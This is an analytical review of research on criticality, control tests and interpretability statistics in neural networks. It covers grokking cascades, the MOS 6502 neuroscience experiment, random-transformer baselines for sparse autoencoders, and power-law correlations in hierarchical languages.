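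*SingularClip* (2026) argues that controlling only the largest singular value isn't enough, because the others can still become very small. A layer with singular values of 1, 1 and 1 preserves differences in all three directions, while a layer with values of 1, 0.01 and 0.01 shrinks differences in two of them a hundredfold. λ is the same for both layers because their largest gain is the same. If small singular values make later tasks hard to learn, a network could lose plasticity while λ stays at zero.

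The penalty's largest reported benefit was in reducing model collapse, the decline in quality when generative models train on the output of earlier models. Vock and Meisel used a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into 20 numbers and reconstructs it from them. The first generation trained on MNIST, and each later one trained on images from the generation before. After 40 generations of ordinary training, a classifier trained on the reconstructions was right 10% of the time, no better than guessing. With the penalty, it was right 94.7% of the time.

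Vock and Meisel interpret the collapse as a sudden transition to subcritical dynamics, because λ became negative at around generation 25, when the images stopped varying. But the negative λ and the loss of variation are partly the same thing, since a decoder that produces the same image whatever numbers it receives has zero gain and an exponent of minus infinity. A penalty that keeps λ near zero directly rules out this outcome. The ordinary networks were closest to criticality between generations 15 and 25, just before they collapsed, so being near criticality did not prevent the collapse. The experiment supports using the penalty against this kind of collapse, but a simple lower limit on the decoder's gain might work as well.

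### A local rule that lowered accuracy

In their 2026 paper, Vock and Meisel asked whether a network could reach criticality without anyone measuring λ. They used a rule inspired by homeostasis in the brain, in which each unit adjusts its own incoming weights:

1. Measure how much the unit's activation varies across a batch of images.
2. Compare this spread with the average spread of the input pixels.
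3. If the unit varies more than the pixels, move some of its incoming weights closer to zero by a fixed step. If it varies less, move them further from zero.

Networks with nine hidden layers reached the same state whether their starting weights were very weak or very strong. Their branching parameter, the ratio of output spread to input spread, approached 1. The rule nearly guarantees this, because it pushes every unit towards the spread of the input. Their λ also approached zero, which is more informative because no unit had any information about λ.

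Vock and Meisel then trained such networks on MNIST and applied the local rule after every step of gradient descent. Gradient descent alone made λ increasingly positive and gave the highest accuracy. As the steps of the local rule got larger, λ stayed closer to zero and accuracy fell.

The two papers are compatible because the penalty is part of the loss and the local rule is not. A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 and 500 units has about 1.3 million weights, and λ is a single number, so many weight settings have the same λ. With the penalty, gradient descent can search for settings that also classify well. The local rule changes randomly chosen weights whether or not this causes errors. In every batch, it adjusts 1% of the incoming weights of half the units, so it changes each weight about nine times over the 1,875 batches in one pass through the data.

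The rule is also stricter than criticality requires. The branching parameter would be 1 if the units' spread matched the input's on average, but the rule pushes each unit towards that value separately. A unit may be useful because it responds to few images, but the rule would still strengthen its weights until it varied as much as the others. The loss of accuracy could therefore come from making the units more alike.

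Vock and Meisel favour the explanation that the two kinds of update conflict. They found that the rule's changes pointed partly against those made by gradient descent, and more so at larger step sizes. They suggest adding a signal about task performance to the rule. A useful control would be to make random weight changes of the same size that don't push the network towards criticality. If these reduced accuracy just as much, criticality would not be the cause.

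Each paper shows a causal effect of a training method, but neither isolates the effect of criticality. The networks also differed in depth, so the comparison between the papers is not controlled. Still, the most accurate networks in the second paper were the furthest from λ = 0, which is a clear counterexample to ranking networks by their distance from it.

Whether a penalty is useful also depends on where training leads without one. *Between Amnesia and Chaos* (2026) added a similar penalty when training networks of simulated oscillators. Training without it already settled near the edge of chaos, so the penalty served mainly as a safeguard. The best distance from that edge can also depend on the task, as it did on the spiking chip.

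### Learning rates and small language models

Gokden changed the dynamics of language models indirectly, through the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The rate rises from near zero to a maximum during a warm-up period, then declines. He trained ten of his 110-million-parameter models, each with a different combination of maximum rate, warm-up and amount of text. He describes those that produced coherent text as near-critical and most of the others as sub-critical.

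In these models, each attention head uses the input to compute extra tables that help determine how strongly tokens influence one another. Gokden gave each model 100 film reviews to continue and compared the tables after the prompt with those after the model had written up to 256 more tokens. The order parameter is the typical difference between the two sets of tables, divided by the absolute value of their mean. It is zero if the tables don't depend on the text.

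The last column below gives the average score on eight benchmarks of common-sense reasoning, question answering and language understanding. The first five models produced coherent text.

| Maximum learning rate | Warm-up steps | Order parameter | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0012 | 2,000 | 0.022 | 39.16 |
| 0.0010 | 1,000 | 0.000013 | 39.35 |
| 0.0009 | 2,000 | 0.00051 | 39.14 |
| 0.0008 | 4,000 | 0.0000092 | 39.33 |
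| 0.0011 (five times more text) | 2,000 | 0 | 40.21 |
| 0.0010 | 2,000 | 184 | 37.77 |
| 0.0008 | 2,000 | 44 | 36.44 |
| 0.0006 | 2,000 | 18 | 36.81 |
| 0.0006 | 6,000 | 16 | 36.08 |
| 0.0003 | 2,000 | 47 | 35.77 |

The order parameter separates the two groups perfectly, but reading a few words of output would also separate them. Gokden claims that the order parameter can replace benchmarks, which would require it to rank the working models too.

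Within each group, the evidence for a ranking is poor. The first four models differ about 2,400-fold in their order parameter but by only 0.21 points in average score. One of the eight tests, OpenBookQA, has 500 questions, so its score has a standard error of about 2 points, which alone could shift the average by 0.25. The fifth model scored higher, but it also trained on five times as much text. Among the failed models, the one with the largest order parameter had the best score.

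The benchmarks are also a weak test of models this size. On two of the eight, the failed models scored higher on average than the working ones. One was ARC-Challenge, where the working models scored between 21% and 23%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

Dividing by the mean causes a further problem, because some tables contain positive and negative numbers that nearly cancel. Gokden also calculated the order parameter for an earlier table in the same chain of computation. There, one failed model had a value of 3,794 and another had 15. The first model's tables varied less (0.07 compared with 0.10), but its mean was close to zero. A follow-up, *Power law graph attention* (Gokden, 2026), avoids this problem by dividing by the typical size of the entries instead.

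The experiment can't show that criticality produces reasoning, because the learning rate and warm-up could affect the tables and the quality of the text separately. Gokden also did not measure avalanches or a correlation length. The boundary between success and failure is irregular. With 2,000 warm-up steps, maximum rates of 0.0009, 0.0011 and 0.0012 worked, while 0.0010 failed after a sudden spike in the loss. With only one run per setting, some of these outcomes may be due to chance.

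The follow-up raises the possibility that leaked information could explain the results without criticality. A model computes its tables from the whole passage, which during training includes the tokens the model is learning to predict. If the tables depend on the text, they can leak information about those tokens. A model might then use the leak to reach a low training loss, but fail when it has to write text whose later tokens don't exist yet. The sub-critical models did reach a lower training loss than the working ones, which Gokden had attributed to overfitting.

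If the leak is responsible, a small order parameter is a good sign because constant tables can't leak anything. Gokden does not claim that this happened and proposes measuring it during training. A more direct test would be to repeat the failed runs with tables computed only from earlier tokens, an option the follow-up describes. If those runs produced coherent text while the tables still varied, the order parameter would not be measuring an ability to reason.

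Gokden also proves that a model with exactly constant tables is equivalent to one with ordinary attention and a fixed table in each head. A perfect order parameter therefore means that the unusual part of the architecture no longer responds to the input. In the follow-up, he treats self-organised criticality as a hypothesis. For now, the order parameter can help flag failed runs in this architecture, but it can't replace benchmarks.

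### Grokking and an earthquake model

Some networks memorise their training examples early but begin to answer new ones correctly only much later, often suddenly. This late jump is called grokking. A standard example is modular addition, in which a network learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. In *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, Ping Wang looked in the gradients for a sign of the jump.

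Wang fed the gradients into a model originally designed for earthquakes. He connected the parameters in a random graph unrelated to the network's own connections. Any parameter whose gradient is among the largest 10% passes 30% of it on to its neighbours in the graph. This may push some of them over the threshold, and the process repeats for up to 20 rounds. The size of the cascade is the total number of times parameters pass gradient on.

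Wang then compared small transformers of six widths, with between 6,635 and 115,003 parameters. He fitted the largest cascade as

s_max ∝ N^D

where N is the number of parameters. On modular addition, D fell from 1.12 before grokking to 0.92 after it. Wang interprets D = 1 as a critical boundary that networks cross when they begin to generalise.

D is easier to interpret as a comparison between small and large models. At D = 1.12, the largest model has about 41% more cascade events per parameter than the smallest, and at D = 0.92 it has about 20% fewer. At D = 1, the number of events per parameter doesn't depend on model size. We would expect D to be near 1 because the first round involves 10% of the parameters in a model of any size. Random, independent gradients also gave D = 1.00.

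Wang acknowledges this and relies on D crossing 1, not on its exact value. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) reports a crossing in the opposite direction on a second task, XOR, where the network should output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. D rose from 0.90 to 1.20 during learning. Wang suggests that D = 1 attracts both kinds of network, but neither stayed there. XOR also has only four possible inputs, and the network trains on all of them, so the task can't show a jump from memorising to generalising.

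Wang imposed the cascades on the gradients rather than observing them in the network, so they are not evidence that it shows self-organised criticality. Nothing spreads from parameter to parameter in this way during ordinary training. D is still meaningful, since real gradients gave different values from random ones. In one version of the experiment, Wang used the altered gradients to update the weights. When he kept the cascades out of training, D differed by up to 0.14 on modular addition. He considers this small, but the whole change in D at grokking was only 0.20.

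Runs that never generalised served as controls, and their D stayed above 1. According to Wang, successful and failed runs diverged 100 to 200 epochs (passes through the training data) before grokking. At epoch 100, D was about 1.02 for the successful runs and 1.75 for the failed ones. Wang therefore proposes D as an early warning.

The exponent D comes from a fit across models of different sizes, so a single run has no D. Wang sorted the runs into successful and failed groups after training ended. The successful group contained only the six chosen widths, while the failed group included every available width, so the two fits use different sets of models. Some of Wang's models grokked as early as epoch 29, so part of the successful group may already have generalised by epoch 100. The crossing appears only when time is measured relative to when each run grokked, which nobody knows in advance.

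Wang's design therefore shows a difference between groups of runs, but it doesn't yet support predictions about a new run. It also can't show that D affects grokking, since Wang did not change D to see whether grokking came sooner or later. A fairer test of prediction would use the number of cascade events per parameter, which, unlike D, can be measured in a single run. Wang could choose a cutoff from existing runs and apply it to new ones before their outcomes were known.

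*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) came closer to both kinds of test with a different statistic. Xu updates the weights on one batch of training examples and then another, and repeats this from the same starting weights with the order reversed. The difference between the two results, adjusted for the size of the gradients, measures the curvature of the loss. Xu can calculate it within a single run and decided beforehand what would count as a rise.

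The statistic rose before grokking in 26 of 27 runs that grokked. These runs covered two tasks, translating simple commands into actions and tracking the depth of nested brackets. But in the slowest runs, the rise came after only 3% to 10% of the time to grokking, so it gave little indication of when grokking would happen.

Xu also changed training to increase the statistic, which made grokking happen about 32% earlier on the first task and 50% earlier on the second but had no effect on modular arithmetic. Suppressing part of the gradient delayed or prevented grokking on all of these tasks. The speed-ups are better evidence for a causal role than the delays, because removing part of the gradient could slow any kind of learning.

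## Control tests on systems whose computation is known or absent

Changing how a network trains can show whether a statistic and performance change together. A more direct check is to calculate the statistic on a system that researchers already understand, or on one that has learned nothing. This is similar to using null models for brain recordings.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this on the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. An earlier project had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out the connections among its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to run games in simulation. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall with nobody playing, so the recordings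 cover only the games' start-up.

Engineers know how this chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then either changes a number in one of its registers (small stores inside the chip) or exchanges a signal with the outside. Then it reads the next instruction. A useful analysis should recover at least part of this description.

To imitate field potentials, Jonas and Kording summed transistor switching in each of five regions of the chip, giving more weight to transistors near the region's centre, and smoothed the totals over four time steps. The signals looked much like brain recordings. Each region had its own rhythms, and the strength of the fluctuations fell with frequency roughly as a power law. Some neuroscientists treat such a spectrum as a strong sign of self-organised criticality, which is very unlikely in a deterministic, clocked chip. Jonas and Kording had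 expected much sharper peaks in the spectrum.

The chip's power law is only approximate. The spectra come from windows of 256 time steps, which cover at most a 128-fold range of frequencies, and the smoothing lowers the high end of that range. The study didn't measure avalanches, so the chip is a counterexample only to inferring criticality from a spectrum. Nobody knows whether it would satisfy the exponent relation or pass a shape collapse.

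The pooled signals reveal little about the chip because they don't record which transistors switched. For example, changing an eight-bit register from 0 to either 1 (00000001 in binary) or 128 (10000000) flips a single bit. Both changes add about the same amount to the regional signal, but the program may do different things with the two numbers.

Another analysis reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals. Two of them followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and a third followed the chip's switching between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the chip, but Jonas and Kording recognised them by comparing the six signals with 25 whose purpose they already knew, and neuroscientists have no such set of known signals for the brain.

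Studying transistors one at a time didn't help much either. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, disabling any one of 1,565 had no effect, and 186 were necessary for only one game. Each of these 186 performs some simple operation, such as part of an addition, that happens to matter for one game's start-up, so it would be wrong to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". Recording individual units is therefore not enough to explain a computation, even though it keeps information that pooling discards.

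### How far a chip resembles a brain

Critics called the comparison unfair. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called it "provocative, but misleading". Brains vary in their response to the same situation, have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and change their connections as they learn. A processor does none of this, and it keeps its programs separate from its hardware. Michael Lewicki told Communications of the ACM that one group's failure to understand a chip doesn't mean a whole field will fail to understand the brain after decades of developing specialised tools. He agreed that more data would not be enough without theories to explain it.

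Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, describes an experiment that Jonas and Kording left out. A researcher could control the inputs to a few transistors and watch the output to identify logic gates, then larger circuits such as adders, and eventually describe the whole chip. This is harder in a brain because nobody knows whether brains divide into modules this way.

These objections are strong against the claim that neuroscience's methods would fail on the brain, and Jonas and Kording advise scepticism about generalising from processors. They matter less when the chip is used as a control. A single system with a roughly power-law spectrum and no plausible critical point shows that the spectrum is not sufficient evidence of criticality, however little the system resembles a brain. It doesn't show how often such a spectrum would mislead researchers studying real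 brains.

Lindsay (2022) argues in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that artificial networks are a better place to test these methods. The networks learn their tasks, their units combine weighted inputs, and researchers can observe and alter every part. Lindsay considers it an advantage that nobody knows in advance what algorithm a trained network uses, because a known answer can influence how researchers interpret their results. She proposes judging a method by whether its findings lead to correct predictions about new experiments. One such test would be to switch on one extra unit to check an estimated branching parameter.

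### Trained and random transformers

An untrained language model is a natural control because it has the architecture of a trained one but has learned nothing. Researchers have used such models to test sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for interpreting activations. An autoencoder approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂ + z₃·d₃ + …

Here the d's are a long list of fixed directions, called features, and nearly all of the z's are zero for any given token. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something recognisable, such as legal terminology. To check this automatically, one language model describes the texts in which a feature is active, and a model uses that description to predict which marked tokens activate it. The average score for these predictions over many features is an aggregate activation statistic.

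Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings and unembedding matrix left in place
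- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with a new random vector as input each time a token appeared

In the largest model, the trained version and the three random-weight versions had overlapping scores. Only the version with random inputs scored close to chance. The autoencoders also reconstructed activations about equally well in the trained and random-weight versions, even though the random-weight versions predicted text very poorly.

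The scores did separate trained from random models in some cases. In the smallest Pythia models, the random versions scored noticeably lower, and a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues also found a statistic that distinguished the models better. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained models but not in the random ones, whose features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Such features are easy to describe, which would explain their high scores.

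Random layers can preserve this simple structure because matrix multiplication is linear. If an activation is z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives z₁·(W·d₁) + z₂·(W·d₂). This changes the directions but keeps the same few coefficients, so an autoencoder can still find them. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, but left open which effect matters more.

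One possible defense of the scores is that the autoencoders correctly describe what a random network does, which is to pass on the identity of each token. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility. They claim only that a high average score can't show that autoencoders find anything more than this in trained models.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. They fixed or restricted either the features' directions or the patterns that activate them, and trained the rest as usual.

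| Test | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The gaps are small, but one of the baselines is not fully random. Each of its directions starts at random and can move until its cosine similarity with that starting point falls to 0.8. That is far enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to the starting point. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of the main model tested typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so this baseline can learn a great deal.

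Korznikov and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer, which avoids this problem. They built artificial activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, three of four types of autoencoder reconstructed about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. The fourth found 99.9% of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four types reconstructed about 71% of the variance. The best found 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

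Controls can also help researchers choose between statistics. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used the image model CLIP to compare several measures on trained autoencoders, an untrained autoencoder and random activations. Some measures barely changed in the controls, and one was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. Another fell almost to zero in both controls, as a measure of learned features should.

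### Statistical tests against random models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis, which tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to social emotions. At a threshold of p < 0.05, about 500 of 10,000 independent locations would pass by chance.

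The paper proposes testing findings about a trained network against randomised versions of it. A researcher calculates a statistic for the trained model and for B random models, and then

p = (1 + number of random models that score at least as high)/(B + 1)

The same test could apply to claims about criticality. Suppose a trained network has a branching parameter of 0.97, and 3 of 100 untrained copies are at least as close to 1. Then p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With only 20 untrained copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is still below the usual threshold of 0.05.

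The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some property from a layer's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but none were significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. A random network still gives each word its own pattern, so a probe can probably learn which words occur in positive reviews. For parts of speech, probes did better on BERT than on the random copies only in the middle layers.

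A trained model can also pass a control test that compares it with random layers. In Pythia-160M, probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names. The token embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance, and passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to 38%. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than probes on the random ones. Comparing with random layers therefore separates what the model's layers contribute from what was already in its input.

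An aggregate statistic can easily pass a test that compares a trained model with a random one. Training changes nearly all the weights, so with precise enough measurements almost any statistic will differ between the two. The difference shows only that training affected the statistic, not that the statistic matters for performance.

A significant result can also have more than one explanation. In an example from the paper, two internal units both copy an input, and the output is on if either unit is on. Either unit is sufficient, so disabling one changes nothing. A researcher who only disables units can't tell which one explains the output, but switching each unit on and off while the other keeps working shows that the network uses both.

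### Power laws inherited from text

Random weights are not a complete control for language models, because text has power laws of its own. Word frequencies follow Zipf's law, and the mutual information between two words (the number of bits that one provides about the other) falls roughly as a power law with the distance between them. A network that only looks up a fixed vector for each word has no memory, and its units don't affect each other, but its activations would still have long correlations because the text does.

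The text itself need not be critical either. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) studies artificial languages with a vocabulary of 16 tokens. In the main version, a hidden symbol produces two others, each of those produces two more, and ten rounds produce a text of 1,024 tokens. This resembles a topic dividing into subtopics, sentences and words. Because the rules are known, Kühn and Rosenow could calculate the exact probability of each next token without a trained model.

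They then varied the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the likeliest tokens. If the long correlations came from a critical point, they should follow a power law only near a particular temperature, decay exponentially above it, and level off at long distances below it. Instead, a power law fitted the correlations at every temperature tested, and its exponent changed smoothly with temperature.

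The reason is the shape of the tree. Tokens that are r places apart are connected through a common ancestor, by a path of about 2·log₂ r links. In a simplified version with two symbols, each link multiplies the correlation by a factor q below 1. The correlation is then q^(2·log₂ r), and the mutual information, which is roughly proportional to its square, becomes

I(r) ∝ r^(−α), where α = −4·log₂ q

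With q = 0.8, the correlation is 0.26 between tokens 8 places apart and 0.07 between tokens 64 places apart. If each token instead depended only on the one before it, with the same factor, the correlation would be 0.17 at 8 places and less than a millionth at 64. The tree produces a power law for any q between 0 and 1, so it needs no tuning.

The evidence is weakest at high temperatures, where so little mutual information remained that some fits used only three levels of the tree. Real language also has a more varied structure than a fixed tree. Nakaishi and colleagues reported in 2024 that text from GPT-2 and Pythia shows signs of a critical temperature separating repetitive from incoherent output. Kühn and Rosenow don't dispute this, but their result means power-law correlations in text can't establish such a transition on their own. The same applies to correlations in the activations the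 text produces.

### A ladder of controls

No single control covers the text, signals, architecture and training. The table below orders five controls by how they change the system, from altering the input to using a different trained model.

| Control | What stays the same | What changes | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled tokens | The network and the word frequencies | Word order | If the statistic survives, it doesn't depend on word order |
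| Phase-randomised signals | Each unit's spectrum | Bursts and other details of timing | If it survives, the spectrum may be enough to explain it |
| Permuted weights | The architecture and the values in each weight matrix | The learned arrangement of those values | If it survives, it doesn't depend on that arrangement |
| Untrained weights | The architecture | Everything learned, including the size of the weights | If it survives, it doesn't require training |
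| Another trained model with equal loss | Average success at predicting text | The architecture or training settings | If the statistic differs, loss alone doesn't determine it |

Partial shuffles preserve some of the text's structure. Exchanging tokens only within each document preserves its topic, and reordering whole sentences preserves the grammar within each sentence. Repeating the measurement at each level of shuffling shows how much text structure a statistic depends on.

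Phase randomisation treats a unit's activation over time as a sum of waves, keeps the strength of each wave and shifts its timing at random. A sharp burst consists of waves of many frequencies that all peak together. Random shifts misalign the peaks and turn the burst into continuous noise with the same spectrum. If power-law avalanches remain, they don't depend on real bursts. Using the same random shifts for every unit preserves the correlations between units, while separate shifts destroy them. This control can't test a branching parameter from multistep regression, because that estimate depends only on correlations over time, which the spectrum determines.

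Permuting weights has to mean shuffling the individual values inside each matrix, because reordering whole units together with all their connections would leave the network's behaviour unchanged. Permuted weights match a trained model more closely than untrained ones do because they keep the trained weights' sizes. This can affect the results. In some of Heap and colleagues' measurements, random weights with the trained model's mean and variance gave results closer to the trained model than the original untrained weights did.

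*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends rotating the activations as a control, but this is useful only for some statistics. A rotation mixes the units but preserves all distances between activation vectors, so it does not change spectral measures such as the participation ratio. It can change avalanche sizes, because they depend on which units cross a threshold. If the sizes change a lot, they depend on the choice of units as well as on the overall pattern of activity.

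The comparison at equal loss is the most relevant to claims about capability. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used it to test whether forcing most units to be silent makes the rest easier to interpret. The sparse model scored 43% higher on automated interpretability than a dense model with the same loss, so the improvement did not simply reflect a difference in prediction. Kulkarni and colleagues' small language models provide a similar comparison for the spectral measures, since models with nearly the same loss had very different effective ranks.

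The controls are most informative when combined. If a language model's power-law avalanches survive permuting the weights but disappear when the tokens are shuffled, they most likely come from the structure of the text, which even a scrambled network passes on. If the avalanches survive shuffling the tokens but disappear when the weights are permuted, the learned weights are a better explanation. Neither result would show that a critical point causes the avalanches.

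### Shuffling the output vocabulary

Even a statistic that passes all these tests can't determine what a model is able to do. For example, a language model's token scores are U·h, where h is the last layer's activation vector and U is the unembedding matrix. If we shuffle the rows of U so that every token receives some other token's score, the model might predict "spoon" where it previously predicted "Paris".

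If both models read the same fixed text, their hidden activations are identical. But the shuffled model's accuracy, averaged over all possible shuffles, is 1 in 50,000, however accurate the original was. So no formula that uses only hidden activations can give the right accuracy for both models, even with a complete recording of every unit. The same limit applies to any branching parameter, avalanche exponent or effective rank calculated from that recording.

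Measures that include the output layer may not distinguish a working classifier from a broken one. Vock and Meisel's two measures for image classifiers use the average size of the output scores and the largest gain from input to output. Shuffling which score belongs to which of the 1,000 classes changes neither quantity, but it would reduce a classifier's accuracy from 80% to about 0.1% on average.

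The argument holds only for fixed text. When a model generates text, its earlier output becomes part of its input, so a shuffled model would soon produce nonsense that changes its activations. The argument also applies only to the model's performance. The shuffled model's hidden activations still contain everything needed to predict the next token, and restoring the order of the rows would recover the original accuracy. A researcher could detect this information by training a new output layer on the activations, but that requires knowing which next token belongs to each activation, and a pooled statistic discards this pairing.

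Supporters of activation statistics can reasonably reply that nobody trains models with shuffled vocabularies. Ordinary training adjusts the output layer and the hidden layers together, so a statistic of the hidden layers might still predict performance among normally trained models. Height predicts reading ability among schoolchildren because both increase with age, although height has no direct effect on reading. Effective rank and accuracy could be similarly related during training, since both change as a model learns.

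Such a prediction is useful only if it adds to what researchers can already predict from a language model's loss, its size and the amount of training. Anyone who can record the model's activations on a text can usually calculate its loss on the same text with little extra computation. An activation statistic could add something by predicting, for example, how much a model will deteriorate when its weights are stored with fewer digits. Researchers would also need to choose the formula using one group of models and test it on model families outside that group.
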